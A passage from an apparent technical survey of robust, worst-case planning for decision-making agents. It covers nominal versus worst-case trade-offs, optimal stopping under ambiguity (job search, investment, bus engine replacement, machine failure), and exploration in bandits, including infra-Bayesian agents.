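| 0 | 18.76 | 25.68 | 0.6 |

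Near the nominal end of the curve, a small increase in nominal cost brings a much larger reduction in worst-case cost. The policy for λ = 0.9 differs from the nominal one in only three decisions: it replaces a machine in condition 4 when 16, 12 or 7 decisions remain, where the nominal policy would run it once more. This adds 0.4 per cent to the nominal cost and takes 5 per cent off the worst-case cost. The policy for λ = 0.5 achieves almost three quarters of the possible reduction in worst-case cost, with less than a fifth of the increase in nominal cost that full robustness requires. Moving from there to full robustness adds another 1.60 to the nominal cost and takes only 0.95 off the worst-case cost.

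The rates come in this order because the curve never bends inwards, which means that the first units of nominal performance the agent gives up always add at least as much protection as later ones. The rate can also stay constant, as in the choice between the safe and the risky action, where it is 2 along the whole curve and no point stands out as a place to stop.

The weight λ also sets the rate at which the agent trades nominal performance for worst-case performance. The agent gives up one unit of nominal performance only if it gains at least λ/(1 − λ) units in the worst case, which is 9 units for λ = 0.9 and 1 unit for λ = 0.5. A designer may find it easier to choose an acceptable rate than to pick λ directly. The rates are also a better guide than the shape of the plotted curve, because a bend can look sharp or gentle depending on the scales of the axes.

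Even the rates depend on the uncertainty set. If the designer doubled the possible error in every running cost, moving from the λ = 0.5 policy to the worst-case policy would reduce worst-case cost by 2.2 units for each unit of added nominal cost, instead of 0.6.

Engineers make similar comparisons when they design chemical plants. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) call the nominal loss the price of robustness and compute it separately for each objective, such as cost or environmental impact. They keep the robust plant design fixed but re-optimise the adjustable operating settings, such as a reactor's temperature, for nominal conditions. Without this step, the price would include losses that operators could avoid.

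### Simulated running costs

Xu and Mannor also simulated each policy on the curve 300 times, with running costs drawn uniformly from their intervals. They summarised the costs by raising each to a power α, averaging the results, and taking the α-th root. For α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and larger values give more weight to high costs. At α = 1,000 the result is within 1 per cent of the highest of the 300 costs. Policies with λ close to 1 did well for small α and badly for large α.

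Because the nominal costs were correct on average in this simulation, it shows that the more robust policies have less variable costs but does not test them against a wrong nominal model. Xu later ran such a test, in which the true running cost fell in the upper half of its interval with probability 0.5, 0.7 or 1. For each probability, Xu drew 300 sets of running costs and averaged 300 runs for each set.

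The nominal policy had the lowest mean cost when the probability was 0.5, but its performance fell sharply as the probability rose. The worst-case policy was too cautious even at a probability of 1. Policies from the middle of the curve did better than either extreme, and Xu singles out λ = 0.9 because it greatly improves robustness while only slightly reducing mean performance.

One can predict these results from the curve. At a probability of 1, the running costs are on average halfway between their nominal values and their upper limits. With known transitions, the total cost is linear in the running costs, so the expected total is also halfway between the nominal and worst-case totals. That gives 23.0 for λ = 1, 22.3 for λ = 0.9, 21.9 for λ = 0.5 and 22.2 for λ = 0.

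### Sweeping the radius

Instead of varying λ, a designer could run an ordinary worst-case planner with several different radii. If only the rewards are uncertain, this produces the same policies. Suppose the designer shrinks the set towards the nominal rewards, so that every possible error is a fraction ρ of its original size. The worst-case value over the smaller set is then

(1 − ρ)P(π) + ρR(π),

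where R still refers to the full set. This is the weighted objective with λ = 1 − ρ. It also explains why λ = 0.5 did best when the running costs were halfway to their limits.

When the intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, the equivalence means that changing λ has the same effect as changing the confidence level. Changing the confidence level multiplies every radius by the same factor, and halving the radius of a 95 per cent interval lowers its guaranteed confidence to about 20 per cent. A designer who uses 95 per cent intervals and sets λ to 0.5 therefore gets the same policy as a pure worst-case planner with 20 per cent intervals.

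Xu objects that shrinking the set excludes some possible values, which leaves no guarantee against them. When only the rewards are uncertain, this problem affects the guarantee that the planner reports but not the policy, and the designer can still compute the policy's worst case over the full set. The parametric program has a different advantage. It finds every kink, while a sweep over a few radii can skip policies that are optimal only within a narrow range.

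The equivalence fails when transitions are uncertain, because the return is no longer linear in the uncertain quantities. For agents that maximise their average reward per step, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that some nominally optimal policy has a worst-case value within σH₀ of the best possible at radius σ. Here H₀ is a constant that depends on the problem. If σH₀ is below the loss that the designer can tolerate, solving the nominal problem well is enough. At larger radii the bound gives no such assurance, and the designer needs a way to compute the trade-off.

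### When the best action depends on the past

The weighted objective is much harder to maximise when the transitions are uncertain, as Xu and Mannor show with a small example. An agent starts on one of two roads with equal probability. The first road leads to a reward of 10 under the nominal model, but to a junction in the worst case. The second always leads to the same junction. At the junction, a safe action gives a reward of 5, while a risky one gives 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. The last column below is the weighted objective for λ = 0.5.

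| Behaviour at the junction | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Always risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Risky only after the second road | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

The best policy has to remember which road the agent took, although the junction offers the same actions and rewards either way. Under the nominal model, an agent on the first road never reaches the junction, so its action there affects only the worst-case return, for which the safe action is better. After the second road, the risky action gains 3 under the nominal model and loses 1 in the worst case, so it is worth taking.

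If we interpret λ as the probability that the nominal model is right, reaching the junction by the first road rules that model out, so the agent should stop giving it any weight. When the rewards are uncertain but the transitions are known, the path gives no evidence about whether the nominal model is right, because any given path has the same probability under every reward function.

Memory makes the general problem hard because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and each history may require a different action. The problem would still be hard if the worst-case model were known in advance. Grand-Clément notes that maximising the average of an agent's returns in two known models with different transitions is already NP-hard.

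Xu avoids the difficulty by changing the objective. The agent weights the nominal and worst-case transitions separately in each state, again with λ and 1 − λ, instead of weighting two whole models. Earlier transitions then give no information about the next one, so the agent can plan backwards from the last step. This takes polynomial time for suitable convex sets. When the transitions are known, the policies are the same as those for the original weighted sum. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) extends the idea to a series of nested uncertainty sets, each with its own confidence level.

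With uncertain transitions, the new objective can lead to an inefficient policy. At the junction, the risky action is now worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, more than the safe action's 5, so the agent takes it after either road. Its nominal return is 9 and its worst-case return is 4, whereas an agent that remembered which road it took could get 9 and 4.5.

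## When worst-case planning makes an agent wait or stop waiting

Worst-case planning can delay an action or bring it forward, depending on whether acting or waiting loses more value in the worst case. In the machine example, the worst-case policy replaced the machine earlier than the nominal policy did, even though replacement was expensive.

### A project and an offer

Suppose an agent can start a project now, which pays 3 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The agent can also wait one step, learn whether the project is good, and start it only if it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are

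starting now: 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1
waiting: 0.9 × 3p = 2.7p.

At the nominal p = 0.8, starting is worth 2.2 and waiting is worth 2.16, so an ordinary learner starts. If p could be as low as 0.6, the worst-case value is 1.4 for starting and 1.62 for waiting, so a robust learner waits.

Suppose instead that the agent holds an offer of 1. If it turns the offer down, the next step brings 2 with probability p and 0.5 otherwise, again discounted by 0.9. At the nominal p = 0.6, waiting is worth 1.26, so an ordinary learner waits. At a worst-case p of 0.4, waiting is worth 0.99, so a robust learner accepts the offer.

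| Option | Nominal value | Worst-case value | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the project now | 2.20 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Wait to learn about the project | 2.16 | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| Accept the offer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wait for a better offer | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

The robust learner rejects the nominally better choice when the worst case lowers that choice's value by more than it lowers the alternative's, and the difference is larger than the choice's nominal advantage. For the project, the difference is 0.26 and the advantage is 0.04. For the offer, the difference is 0.27 and the advantage is 0.26, so the learner switches in both cases.

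Waiting to start the project is a much better trade-off than accepting the offer. Waiting lowers nominal performance by 0.04 and raises worst-case performance by 0.22, while accepting the offer lowers nominal performance by 0.26 and raises worst-case performance by 0.01. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of the two scores would go back to waiting for a better offer if the weight on nominal performance exceeded 0.04, but it would start the project only if that weight exceeded 0.85.

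The robust learner accepts the offer only because it might lose the offer by waiting. If the offer stayed open, waiting would be worth 0.9(1 + p), or 1.26 even at p = 0.4, and the learner would wait.

Chance within a known model affects the agent differently from doubt about the model. Suppose the agent knows that p is 0.8, but the project pays 3.25 or −2 instead of 3 or −1. Starting now is still worth 2.2, but waiting is now worth 2.34, because an agent that waits can collect the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. The extra risk makes the agent wait and raises its expected value from 2.2 to 2.34. Doubt about p also makes it wait, but lowers its worst-case expected value from 2.2 to 1.62.

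### Job offers and investments

Economists study such choices as optimal stopping problems, in which an agent decides when to end a process and collect a payoff. Two results about Knightian uncertainty, or low confidence about what the probabilities are, seemed to conflict. In *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2001) considered an unemployed worker who receives a series of wage offers. More risk in the wage distribution raises the worker's reservation wage, the lowest offer worth accepting, so the worker searches longer. Less confidence about the distribution lowers the reservation wage, so the worker stops sooner. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) found that Knightian uncertainty makes a firm wait longer before it builds a factory.

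They explain that a worker ends the uncertainty by accepting a job, whereas a firm takes on uncertainty by investing. The job search therefore resembles the offer above, and the factory resembles the project.

Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, put both results into one model. A state x moves at random within a bounded range. Continuing pays π(x) for one step, and stopping pays Ω(x) and ends the problem. The agent's value is

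V(x) = max{Ω(x), π(x) + β min E[V(x′)]},

where β is the discount factor and the minimum runs over the distributions of the next state x′ that the agent considers possible. Miao and Wang assume that:

- both payoffs are bounded, continuous and increasing in x
- the set of distributions is convex and compact, changes continuously with x, and contains the nominal distribution
- under each distribution, a higher state now makes higher states more likely at the next step.

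The agent knows what it will get if it stops, so the minimum over the uncertainty set appears only in the value of continuing. If a single threshold also separates stopping from continuing, enlarging the set lowers V and makes the agent stop earlier or at the same time.

The effect reverses when the uncertainty is about the payoff from stopping. Miao and Wang show that, for a stopping payoff that does not depend on x, the agent stops later if uncertainty about that payoff grows while uncertainty about continuing stays fixed. When the same uncertainty affects both payoffs, there is no general rule.

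They solve two cases exactly. Both use a contamination set of size ε around a nominal distribution, from which the state is drawn afresh at each step. In the first case, the agent receives the current draw once and the problem ends. In the second, it pays for a project that yields the current draw and then a new draw at every later step. The thresholds below come from applying their formulas to uniform draws between 0 and 1, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a project cost of 4.

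| ε | Accepts a single payment of at least | Starts the project if the current draw is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | never |

The same doubt about future draws makes the agent accept smaller single payments but demand more from projects. At ε = 1, the agent expects the lowest possible draw at every later step, so waiting has no option value. Miao and Wang point out that the agent then follows the textbook rule of acting whenever the net gain is positive, calculated with future profits at their minimum.

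People seem to respond to unknown distributions in the direction the job-search theory predicts. In a laboratory search task reported in *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Knightian Uncertainty* (Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki, 2011), subjects searched for less time and accepted lower scores when they did not know the distribution of scores.

### A threshold that falls while the firm waits longer

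In the main model of Nishimura and Ozaki, a firm owns a patent that never expires and can pay a fixed cost I to start using it. The patent then yields a profit flow π, which grows at an average rate μ with volatility σ. The firm is risk-neutral and discounts at a rate ρ above μ. It considers every model in which the growth rate stays within κσ of μ, and the rate may change from moment to moment. Its worst-case growth rate is therefore μ − κσ, and the patent in use is worth

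W = π / (ρ − μ + κσ).

The firm invests once W reaches αI / (α − 1), where α is the positive solution of

½σ²α(α − 1) + (μ − κσ)α − ρ = 0.

Take ρ = 0.1, μ = 0.02, σ = 0.2 and I = 100.

| κ | Worst-case growth rate | Invests when W reaches | Invests when profit reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 181 | 14.5 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 156 | 15.6 |
| 0.2 | −2% | 141 | 16.9 |

As the uncertainty κ grows, the firm waits longer to invest. The value W required for investment falls, but W is a worst-case value, so a given profit flow also produces a lower W. This second effect is larger, so the profit flow at which the firm invests rises.

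Papers can therefore differ on whether ambiguity raises or lowers "the investment threshold" while agreeing about behaviour. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest*, for example, finds that ambiguity aversion lowers it when the firm is unsure about the investment cost and the growth of the project's value. If a firm receives a project's current value as soon as it invests, doubt about the growth of that value makes waiting less attractive but doesn't affect the payoff from investing now.

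### Planning one step at a time

The calculations above work backwards and choose a new worst case at every step. Riedel (2007), in *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity*, proves that this method gives the best worst-case stopping rule if the set of models is time-consistent, meaning that it also contains any model that follows one member up to some moment and another afterwards. In stopping problems, time-consistency is the counterpart of rectangularity. The theorem also assumes that payoffs are bounded, that the same events are possible under all the models within any finite time, and that the set is compact in a suitable sense.

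Under these conditions, the agent should stop as soon as the payoff from stopping equals the value of the whole problem. Riedel also proves that the set contains a model under which an ordinary planner would find the same value and the same earliest optimal stopping time. In such problems, a robust agent therefore behaves like an ordinary one with a particular pessimistic belief.

The worst-case belief is easy to find when the payoff always rises with the state. If the state can only move up or down at each step, the agent should plan as if the probability of moving up were at its lower limit. Other payoffs have no fixed worst case. *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (Riedel, 2009) shows this with barrier options, whose payoff depends on whether a price has crossed some level. Suppose an option to sell a share comes into force only if the share price first rises to 120. The worst case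 for its owner is a falling price until the option comes into force, and a rising price after that.

If the set is not time-consistent, planning backwards can make the agent stop too soon. In an example by Riedel, an agent watches two tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, the same for both tosses. Stopping after one toss pays 3 for heads and 1 for tails. Stopping after two pays 6 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Suppose stopping before the first toss pays 2.5.

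An agent that always waits for both tosses has an expected payoff of 6 × 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2.67 under either model, so it should wait. An agent that plans backwards reasons differently:

1. After heads, the worst case is that heads has probability 2/3. Waiting is then worth 6 × 1/3 = 2, so the agent would stop and take 3.
2. After tails, the worst case is that heads has probability 1/3. Waiting is again worth 2, which is more than 1, so the agent would wait.
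3. Before the first toss, the worst case is that heads has probability 1/3. Waiting is worth 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 2 = 2.33, so the agent takes the 2.5.

This calculation lets the probability of heads be 1/3 on the first toss and 2/3 on the second. If the coin could change like this, 2.33 would be the right value and stopping would be correct. If the coin is fixed, an agent that stops gives up a guaranteed 2.67. But as in the two-state example with the unknown t, an agent that recalculates its worst case after heads will abandon the better plan.

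Uncertainty sets that let the model change at every step also limit what an agent can learn, and learning is often the reason to wait. Epstein and Ji (2017) combine worst-case planning with learning in a time-consistent model where each unit of time spent watching a signal about an unknown parameter reduces the agent's payoff. They solve for the best time to stop watching and choose.

### Replacing bus engines

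In 1987 the economist John Rust modelled how Harold Zurcher, the maintenance manager of a bus fleet, decided when to replace engines. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, built a robust version of the problem. Each month the agent either replaces a bus's engine, at a cost of 50, or does basic maintenance, which costs 0.4 for every 5,000 miles since the last replacement. Other signs of wear vary at random, so a decision rule gives a probability of replacement at each mileage. These costs are higher than Rust's estimates, under which uncertainty about mileage hardly affected the decisions.

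Blesch and Eisenhauer treated the distance a bus will travel in a month as uncertain. They estimated its distribution from 4,292 monthly records of 37 buses, then defined a Kullback-Leibler set of distributions around the estimate. They chose the set's radius to match a confidence level between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the ordinary rule. In the worst case, the buses travel further.

The robust rule replaces engines later. At 75,000 miles, the ordinary rule has a 25 per cent probability of keeping the old engine for another month. For the robust rule, the probability is 33 per cent at a confidence level of 0.5 and 43 per cent at 0.95. In one simulated history, the ordinary rule replaced the engine after 20 months, at 60,000 miles, and the robust rule with a confidence level of 0.95 replaced it four months later.

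A rough calculation without the random signs of wear shows why. Measure mileage in units of 5,000 miles and let m be the average monthly mileage. Replacing the engine every T months then costs about

50/T + 0.2mT

per month. This is lowest at T = √(250/m), when the mileage is √(250m). The reported data imply an m of about 0.62, so the best time to replace is at about 62,000 miles. In the worst case at the 0.95 level, m is about 0.79 and the best mileage is about 70,000. If buses travel further each month, a new engine gives fewer cheap months for the same 50, so replacement is a worse deal. Here uncertainty counts against replacement, while in Xu and Mannor's maintenance example it counted against running a worn machine.

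The same formula gives the cost per month of each rule.

| Rule | Estimate right (m = 0.62) | Worst case true (m = 0.79) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, replaces at 62,000 miles | 4.98 | 5.66 |
| Robust, replaces at 70,000 miles | 5.02 | 5.62 |

Blesch and Eisenhauer report that the ordinary rule performed about 14 per cent worse than expected when the true mileages followed the worst case for 0.95, which agrees with the rise from 4.98 to 5.66 in the table. The 14 per cent measures the error in the forecast, not the saving from a robust rule, which by this rough calculation is less than 1 per cent. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from heavier use of the buses, which no replacement rule can prevent.

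In simulations of 1,000 buses over 100,000 months, the ordinary rule outperformed both robust rules when the estimated distribution was right or only slightly wrong. The robust rule built for a confidence level of 0.5 outperformed the ordinary rule once the true distribution was as bad as the worst case for a level of 0.2. The rule built for 0.95 did so only once the true distribution was as bad as the worst case for 0.5.

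The robust rules are also more cautious than the data require. Blesch and Eisenhauer estimated one mileage distribution from all 4,292 records, but they sized each uncertainty set as if the estimate used only 55 records, the average number per mileage level. A designer who estimated each level separately would have about that many. If the distribution is the same at every level, using all the records to size the sets would make their radius 78 times smaller and the shift in average mileage roughly nine times smaller.

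Blesch and Eisenhauer then asked which confidence level a designer should choose before seeing any data. For each of a range of true distributions, they drew 100 samples of 55 observations, computed the rule for each confidence level and simulated its costs. The best level was 0.36 under the worst-case criterion, 0.1 under minimax regret and 0 when averaging over a uniform prior, all far below the customary 0.95. Even under the worst-case criterion, the largest set was not the best choice, because a sample from a very bad distribution usually looks bad too, and the ordinary rule adapts to that sample.

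*A data-driven robust approach to a problem of optimal replacement in maintenance* applies similar sets to the wear of a single critical component and reports more stable costs than with traditional methods.

### Stopping a machine that may have failed

Kim (2016), in *Robust Control of Partially Observable Failing Systems*, studies an agent that can't directly observe the condition of the machine it manages. At each step, the agent receives a noisy signal, uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the machine's condition, and decides whether to run the machine or stop it for maintenance. The machine never recovers by itself and eventually fails, and running a failed machine loses money. Nature, the adversary in the worst-case model, can alter the agent's current probabilities and how they will change, but incurs a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler distance from the nominal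 model.

Kim proves that running the machine forever is never optimal, however little the agent trusts its model. If the agent is certain that the machine has failed, running it loses money and cannot improve anything, so the agent should stop. The values of running and stopping change continuously with the agent's probabilities, so it should also stop when it is nearly certain. Under the nominal model, the machine eventually fails and the agent then becomes nearly certain that it has, so the agent stops in finite time with probability 1.

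A simple threshold rule, under which the agent stops once the probability of failure exceeds a fixed level, requires stronger assumptions. Kim proves that this rule is optimal if the machine is either working or failed, and nature can alter how the agent's probabilities will change but not their current values. If the machine has more than two possible conditions, the same restriction on nature ensures that an agent that would stop at two different beliefs would also stop at any mixture of them. Without the restriction, the agent might keep the machine running at a mixture.

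Kim applied the threshold rule to mining equipment, using copper and iron in oil samples as the signals. A working machine earns 90 per step and a failed one loses 90. Stopping costs 450 if the machine still works and 1,000 if it has failed. The nominal rule stops when the probability of failure exceeds 0.87. A robust rule with a fairly low penalty on nature stops at 0.74, and lower penalties reduce the threshold further.

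The robust agent stops the mining machine earlier but replaces the bus engine later. In Kim's problem, stopping the machine ends the decision process, so uncertainty about the future affects only the value of continuing to run it, as in the job search. A bus with a new engine goes back on the road, where its mileage is as uncertain as before, so uncertainty also affects the value of replacing the engine.

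### When delay has an uncertain cost

Whether doing nothing is safe depends on what happens in the meantime. With Kim's discount factor of 0.95, leaving a failed mining machine running forever loses 90 / 0.05 = 1,800, compared with 1,000 for stopping it.

Staying can also be the uncertain option when the agent knows the outcome of leaving. Miao and Wang consider a firm that earns x and pays a fixed cost at each step, and can close at any time for an outside payment. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1 under the nominal model, the fixed cost is 0.5, the payment is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Under their formula, the firm should close when x falls below 0.48, so it tolerates a small loss because x may recover. With contamination of ε = 0.5 in future earnings, the threshold rises to 0.56, so the firm can close while it is still making a small profit.

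If the outside payment is uncertain too, the firm waits longer to close. If there is a 0.5 probability that the payment could be anything down to 0, the firm closes at 0.49, almost the same point as with no uncertainty. If that probability is 1, it closes at 0.43. A designer who saw only the 0.49 threshold might conclude that the firm was ignoring uncertainty, when the effects of two kinds of uncertainty were nearly cancelling out.

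So far, waiting in the project example has reduced the payoff only through the known discount. Suppose it also reduces the payoff by an unknown amount c, perhaps because damage continues in the meantime. At the worst-case p of 0.6, waiting is worth 1.62 − c and starting now is worth 1.4. A robust learner therefore starts at once if c could exceed 0.22.

If the designer leaves c out of the uncertainty set, the agent can do worse than an ordinary learner even in the case it was meant to guard against. Suppose the true c is 0.5 and the agent waits because p might be 0.6. If p is 0.6, the agent gets 1.12, when starting would have given it 1.4. If p is 0.8, it gets 1.66 instead of 2.2.

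Adding c to the set can also make the agent start too soon if a high c and a low p cannot occur together. Suppose a rival may take the project while the agent waits, and rivals are interested only in good projects, so that c rises from 0 at p = 0.6 to 0.4 at p = 0.8. Waiting is then worth 1.62 when p = 0.6 and 1.76 when p = 0.8, so the robust learner should wait. But if the set lets p and c vary separately, the worst case combines p = 0.6 with c = 0.4. Waiting is worth only 1.22 in that case, so the robust learner starts.

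The agent may also be unsure how long it will have to wait. Suppose news about the project arrives at each step with probability s, and the agent waits until it comes. At p = 0.6, this plan is worth

1.62s / (0.1 + 0.9s),

which is 1.62 if the news is certain to arrive at the next step and 1.47 if s is 0.5. Below s = 0.39, waiting is worth less than the 1.4 from starting at once. If the designer cannot rule out that the news will never come, every step of waiting may only postpone the same decision, so the robust learner starts the project immediately.

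## When worst-case planning stops an agent from exploring

Waiting for more data helps an agent only if the data arrive regardless of what it does. Often the agent has to take an action to learn about its reward. In the earlier choice between a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that has averaged 0.6, the Hoeffding radius after 21 observations is 0.30. The risky action's worst case is therefore 0.30, and a worst-case learner chooses the safe action. It would switch after 185 observations with the same average, but the safe action gives no information about the risky one, so the count stays at 21 and the learner never switches. If the risky action's true mean is 0.6, the learner receives 0.1 less reward per step on average than it could.

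An ordinary learner can also get stuck, but only through bad luck. If the risky action pays either 1 or 0, with a true mean of 0.6, there is a 17 per cent chance that the observed average after 21 trials is below 0.5. An ordinary learner would then drop the action and never correct the mistake, whereas the worst-case learner drops it even when the observed average equals the true mean.

### Optimism under uncertainty

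The standard remedy is to value each action at the top of its interval instead of the bottom. After 21 observations the top is 0.90, so an optimistic agent takes the risky action. If the true mean is 0.3 and further trials average the same, the top falls below 0.5 after 79 of them. The agent then returns to the safe action, having earned about 16 less in total than if it had taken the safe action throughout those trials. If the true mean is 0.6 and the trials reflect it, the top never falls below 0.5, and the agent earns 0.1 more per step than the safe action would give for as long as it runs.

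Problems of this kind, with one state and several actions whose average rewards are unknown, are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains why optimism works for these problems. If the optimistic estimate is accurate, the agent is already doing well. If it is too high, taking the action produces data that shrink the interval, so this cannot happen too often. If an estimate is too low, the agent avoids the action and collects no data to correct the estimate.

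The best-known optimistic rule is the upper confidence bound. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a run of N steps, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + 2√(ln N / t),

where t is the number of times it has tried that action. The expected regret then grows no faster than √(N ln N), whereas the stuck learner's grows in proportion to N. The guarantee needs a long run to be worth much. For two actions with rewards between 0 and 1 and means 0.1 apart, one of the bounds that Kosoy quotes works out at 80 ln N + 3, which falls below the stuck learner's 0.1N only after about 7,000 steps.

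### When one trial would settle the matter

A worst-case planner could foresee what it would learn from a trial and count that in the trial's favour. Whether it then explores depends on the uncertainty set, as an example by Grand-Clément shows. The example has one state and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

If the agent cannot observe its rewards, its best strategy is to toss a coin at every step, which guarantees an expected return of 1 / (2(1 − γ)). If it can observe them, it tosses a coin once, sees whether it received 1 or 0, and takes the better action from then on. Its expected return is then 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the guarantee rises from 5 to 9.5, and an agent that knew from the start which action was better would get 10.

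Now suppose the reward function can also be any mixture of the two, so that one action gives a reward of t and the other 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1. At t = 1/2 both actions give 0.5, so every policy collects a total reward of exactly 5. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 5, however much it learns, and the coin-tossing policy already guarantees that much.

| Better action pays | Always toss a coin | Try one, then keep the better |
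|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 9.5 |

In every model, an agent that tries one action and then keeps the better one does at least as well as an agent that tosses a coin, and it does better in all but one. The worst-case rule gives both the same score because it scores them by that one model, where there is nothing to learn. The stricter condition of Abate and colleagues excludes dominated policies such as coin-tossing. Minimax regret would also exclude it, since the largest regret is 5 for the agent that tosses a coin and 0.5 for the agent that learns.

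Observing rewards cannot raise the worst-case guarantee when the set of possible reward functions is convex and compact. Grand-Clément's proof uses the fact that such a set contains a reward function under which no policy can earn more than the best worst-case value.

In the choice between the safe and the risky action, that function is the one with a risky mean of 0.3. Under it, each trial of the risky action earns 0.2 less than the safe action, so the planner strictly prefers the safe one. Even a planner that accounted for everything it might learn would therefore not explore.

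### Ambiguity-averse agents in bandits

Worst-case planning leaves more room for exploration if the designer can put limits on how likely each model is. Suppose the risky action pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, so that one trial reveals which. Let p be the probability that it pays 1. With γ = 0.9 and a safe reward of 0.5, trying the risky action once is worth

10p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 + 5.5p,

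against 5 for playing safe. An agent should therefore try the action if p is at least 0.09, although it would need a p of 0.5 if it looked only at the next reward. If the designer knows that p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the worst case for trying is 5.6, and a robust agent explores. If the designer refuses to put any limit on p, the worst case is 4.5 and the agent never tries.

Economists study this with the Gittins index, the fixed payment per step that an agent would value as much as the option to try an action. Here the index is p / (0.1 + 0.9p). It is 0.91 for an agent that believes p is 0.5, and 0.71 for one that plans for the worst p between 0.2 and 0.8. Anderson (2012) finds more generally that ambiguity-averse agents, which dislike not knowing the average quality of an option, have Gittins indexes below the optimal level and so appear to undervalue information from experiments.

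The Gittins index lets an agent with many options compute one number for each and take the option with the highest. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, prove that such a rule still works for an uncertainty-averse agent if the options are independent, under a somewhat relaxed definition of an optimal choice.

*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) treats the choice between two options as a game against nature and solves it exactly. The agent tries the ambiguous option only if it thinks a good outcome is likely enough, and *Robust Bandit*, a version of the same paper, proves that the required probability rises with the agent's aversion to ambiguity. An outside source of reliable information about the option raises it further, because the agent can wait for good news instead of experimenting. The analysis also gives the compensation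 that someone delegating experiments to an ambiguity-averse agent would need to offer to make it experiment as if it were neutral.

### The infra-Bayesian agent

Infra-Bayesian agents use probabilities where the designer has them and plan for the worst case where the designer does not. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version of such an agent, for problems with one state and finitely many outcomes.

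Its belief is a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and it assigns to a plan the value

λ × (expected return under μ) + b.

The agent scores each plan by its lowest value over the set and picks the plan with the highest score. The designer can combine hypotheses in an ordinary mixture, which takes a weighted average as a Bayesian would, or in a Knightian mixture, which assigns no weights and uses the worst hypothesis for each plan.

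The infra-Bayesian agent needs the offset b to update. After an observation, a Bayesian agent discards the histories that the observation rules out. The infra-Bayesian agent also removes them from μ, but adds to b the return it would have expected in them. This keeps the agent on its original plan in cases where recalculating the worst case would make it switch to another.

Riedel's coin is such a case. Its probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and is the same for both tosses. Waiting for both tosses pays 6 if they differ, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2.67, but an agent that recalculates its worst case after the first toss lands heads takes 3 instead. Under the infra-Bayesian update, the offset is the value of the tails branch, where the agent would also have waited, and it is 1.33 in both models.

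| Probability of heads | Stop and take 3 | Wait for the second toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 + 1.33 = 2.33 | 1.33 + 1.33 = 2.67 |
| 2/3 | 2.00 + 1.33 = 3.33 | 1.33 + 1.33 = 2.67 |
| Worst case | 2.33 | 2.67 |

The first number in each sum is the probability of heads times the expected payoff from that point on. Waiting has the better worst case, so the agent sticks to its plan. The full update also rescales all the values, but this does not change their order. If the set has a single hypothesis, the offset adds the same amount to every option and the agent behaves like a Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this on four ordinary bandits, where the two agents' results were identical.

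Consistency of this kind does not make the agent explore. In the main test of Knightian uncertainty, the agent chooses between two arms that each pay 1 or 0. The probability of a 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The worst-case probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls arm 2, even if arm 1 repeatedly pays more.

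Aryal and colleagues defend this as the correct behaviour, since a hostile mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched. Their defence depends on the assumption that the probabilities can change. If they were fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would lose 0.3 per step forever, and a worst-case learner would not discover this because it would never pull arm 1. Arm 1's lower limit would stay at 0.3, and no observation of arm 2 could bring arm 2's lower limit below 0.4.

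The agent had a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents in the test. Always pulling arm 2 loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while always pulling arm 1 can lose 0.5. But those Bayesian agents started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also choose arm 2. Arm 2's range has both a higher minimum and a higher maximum, so nearly any sensible rule would select it, and the test shows only that a Bayesian agent depends on its prior. A separate test gives the agent something to learn by including an arm that sometimes causes a catastrophic loss.

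### Learning how bad nature can be

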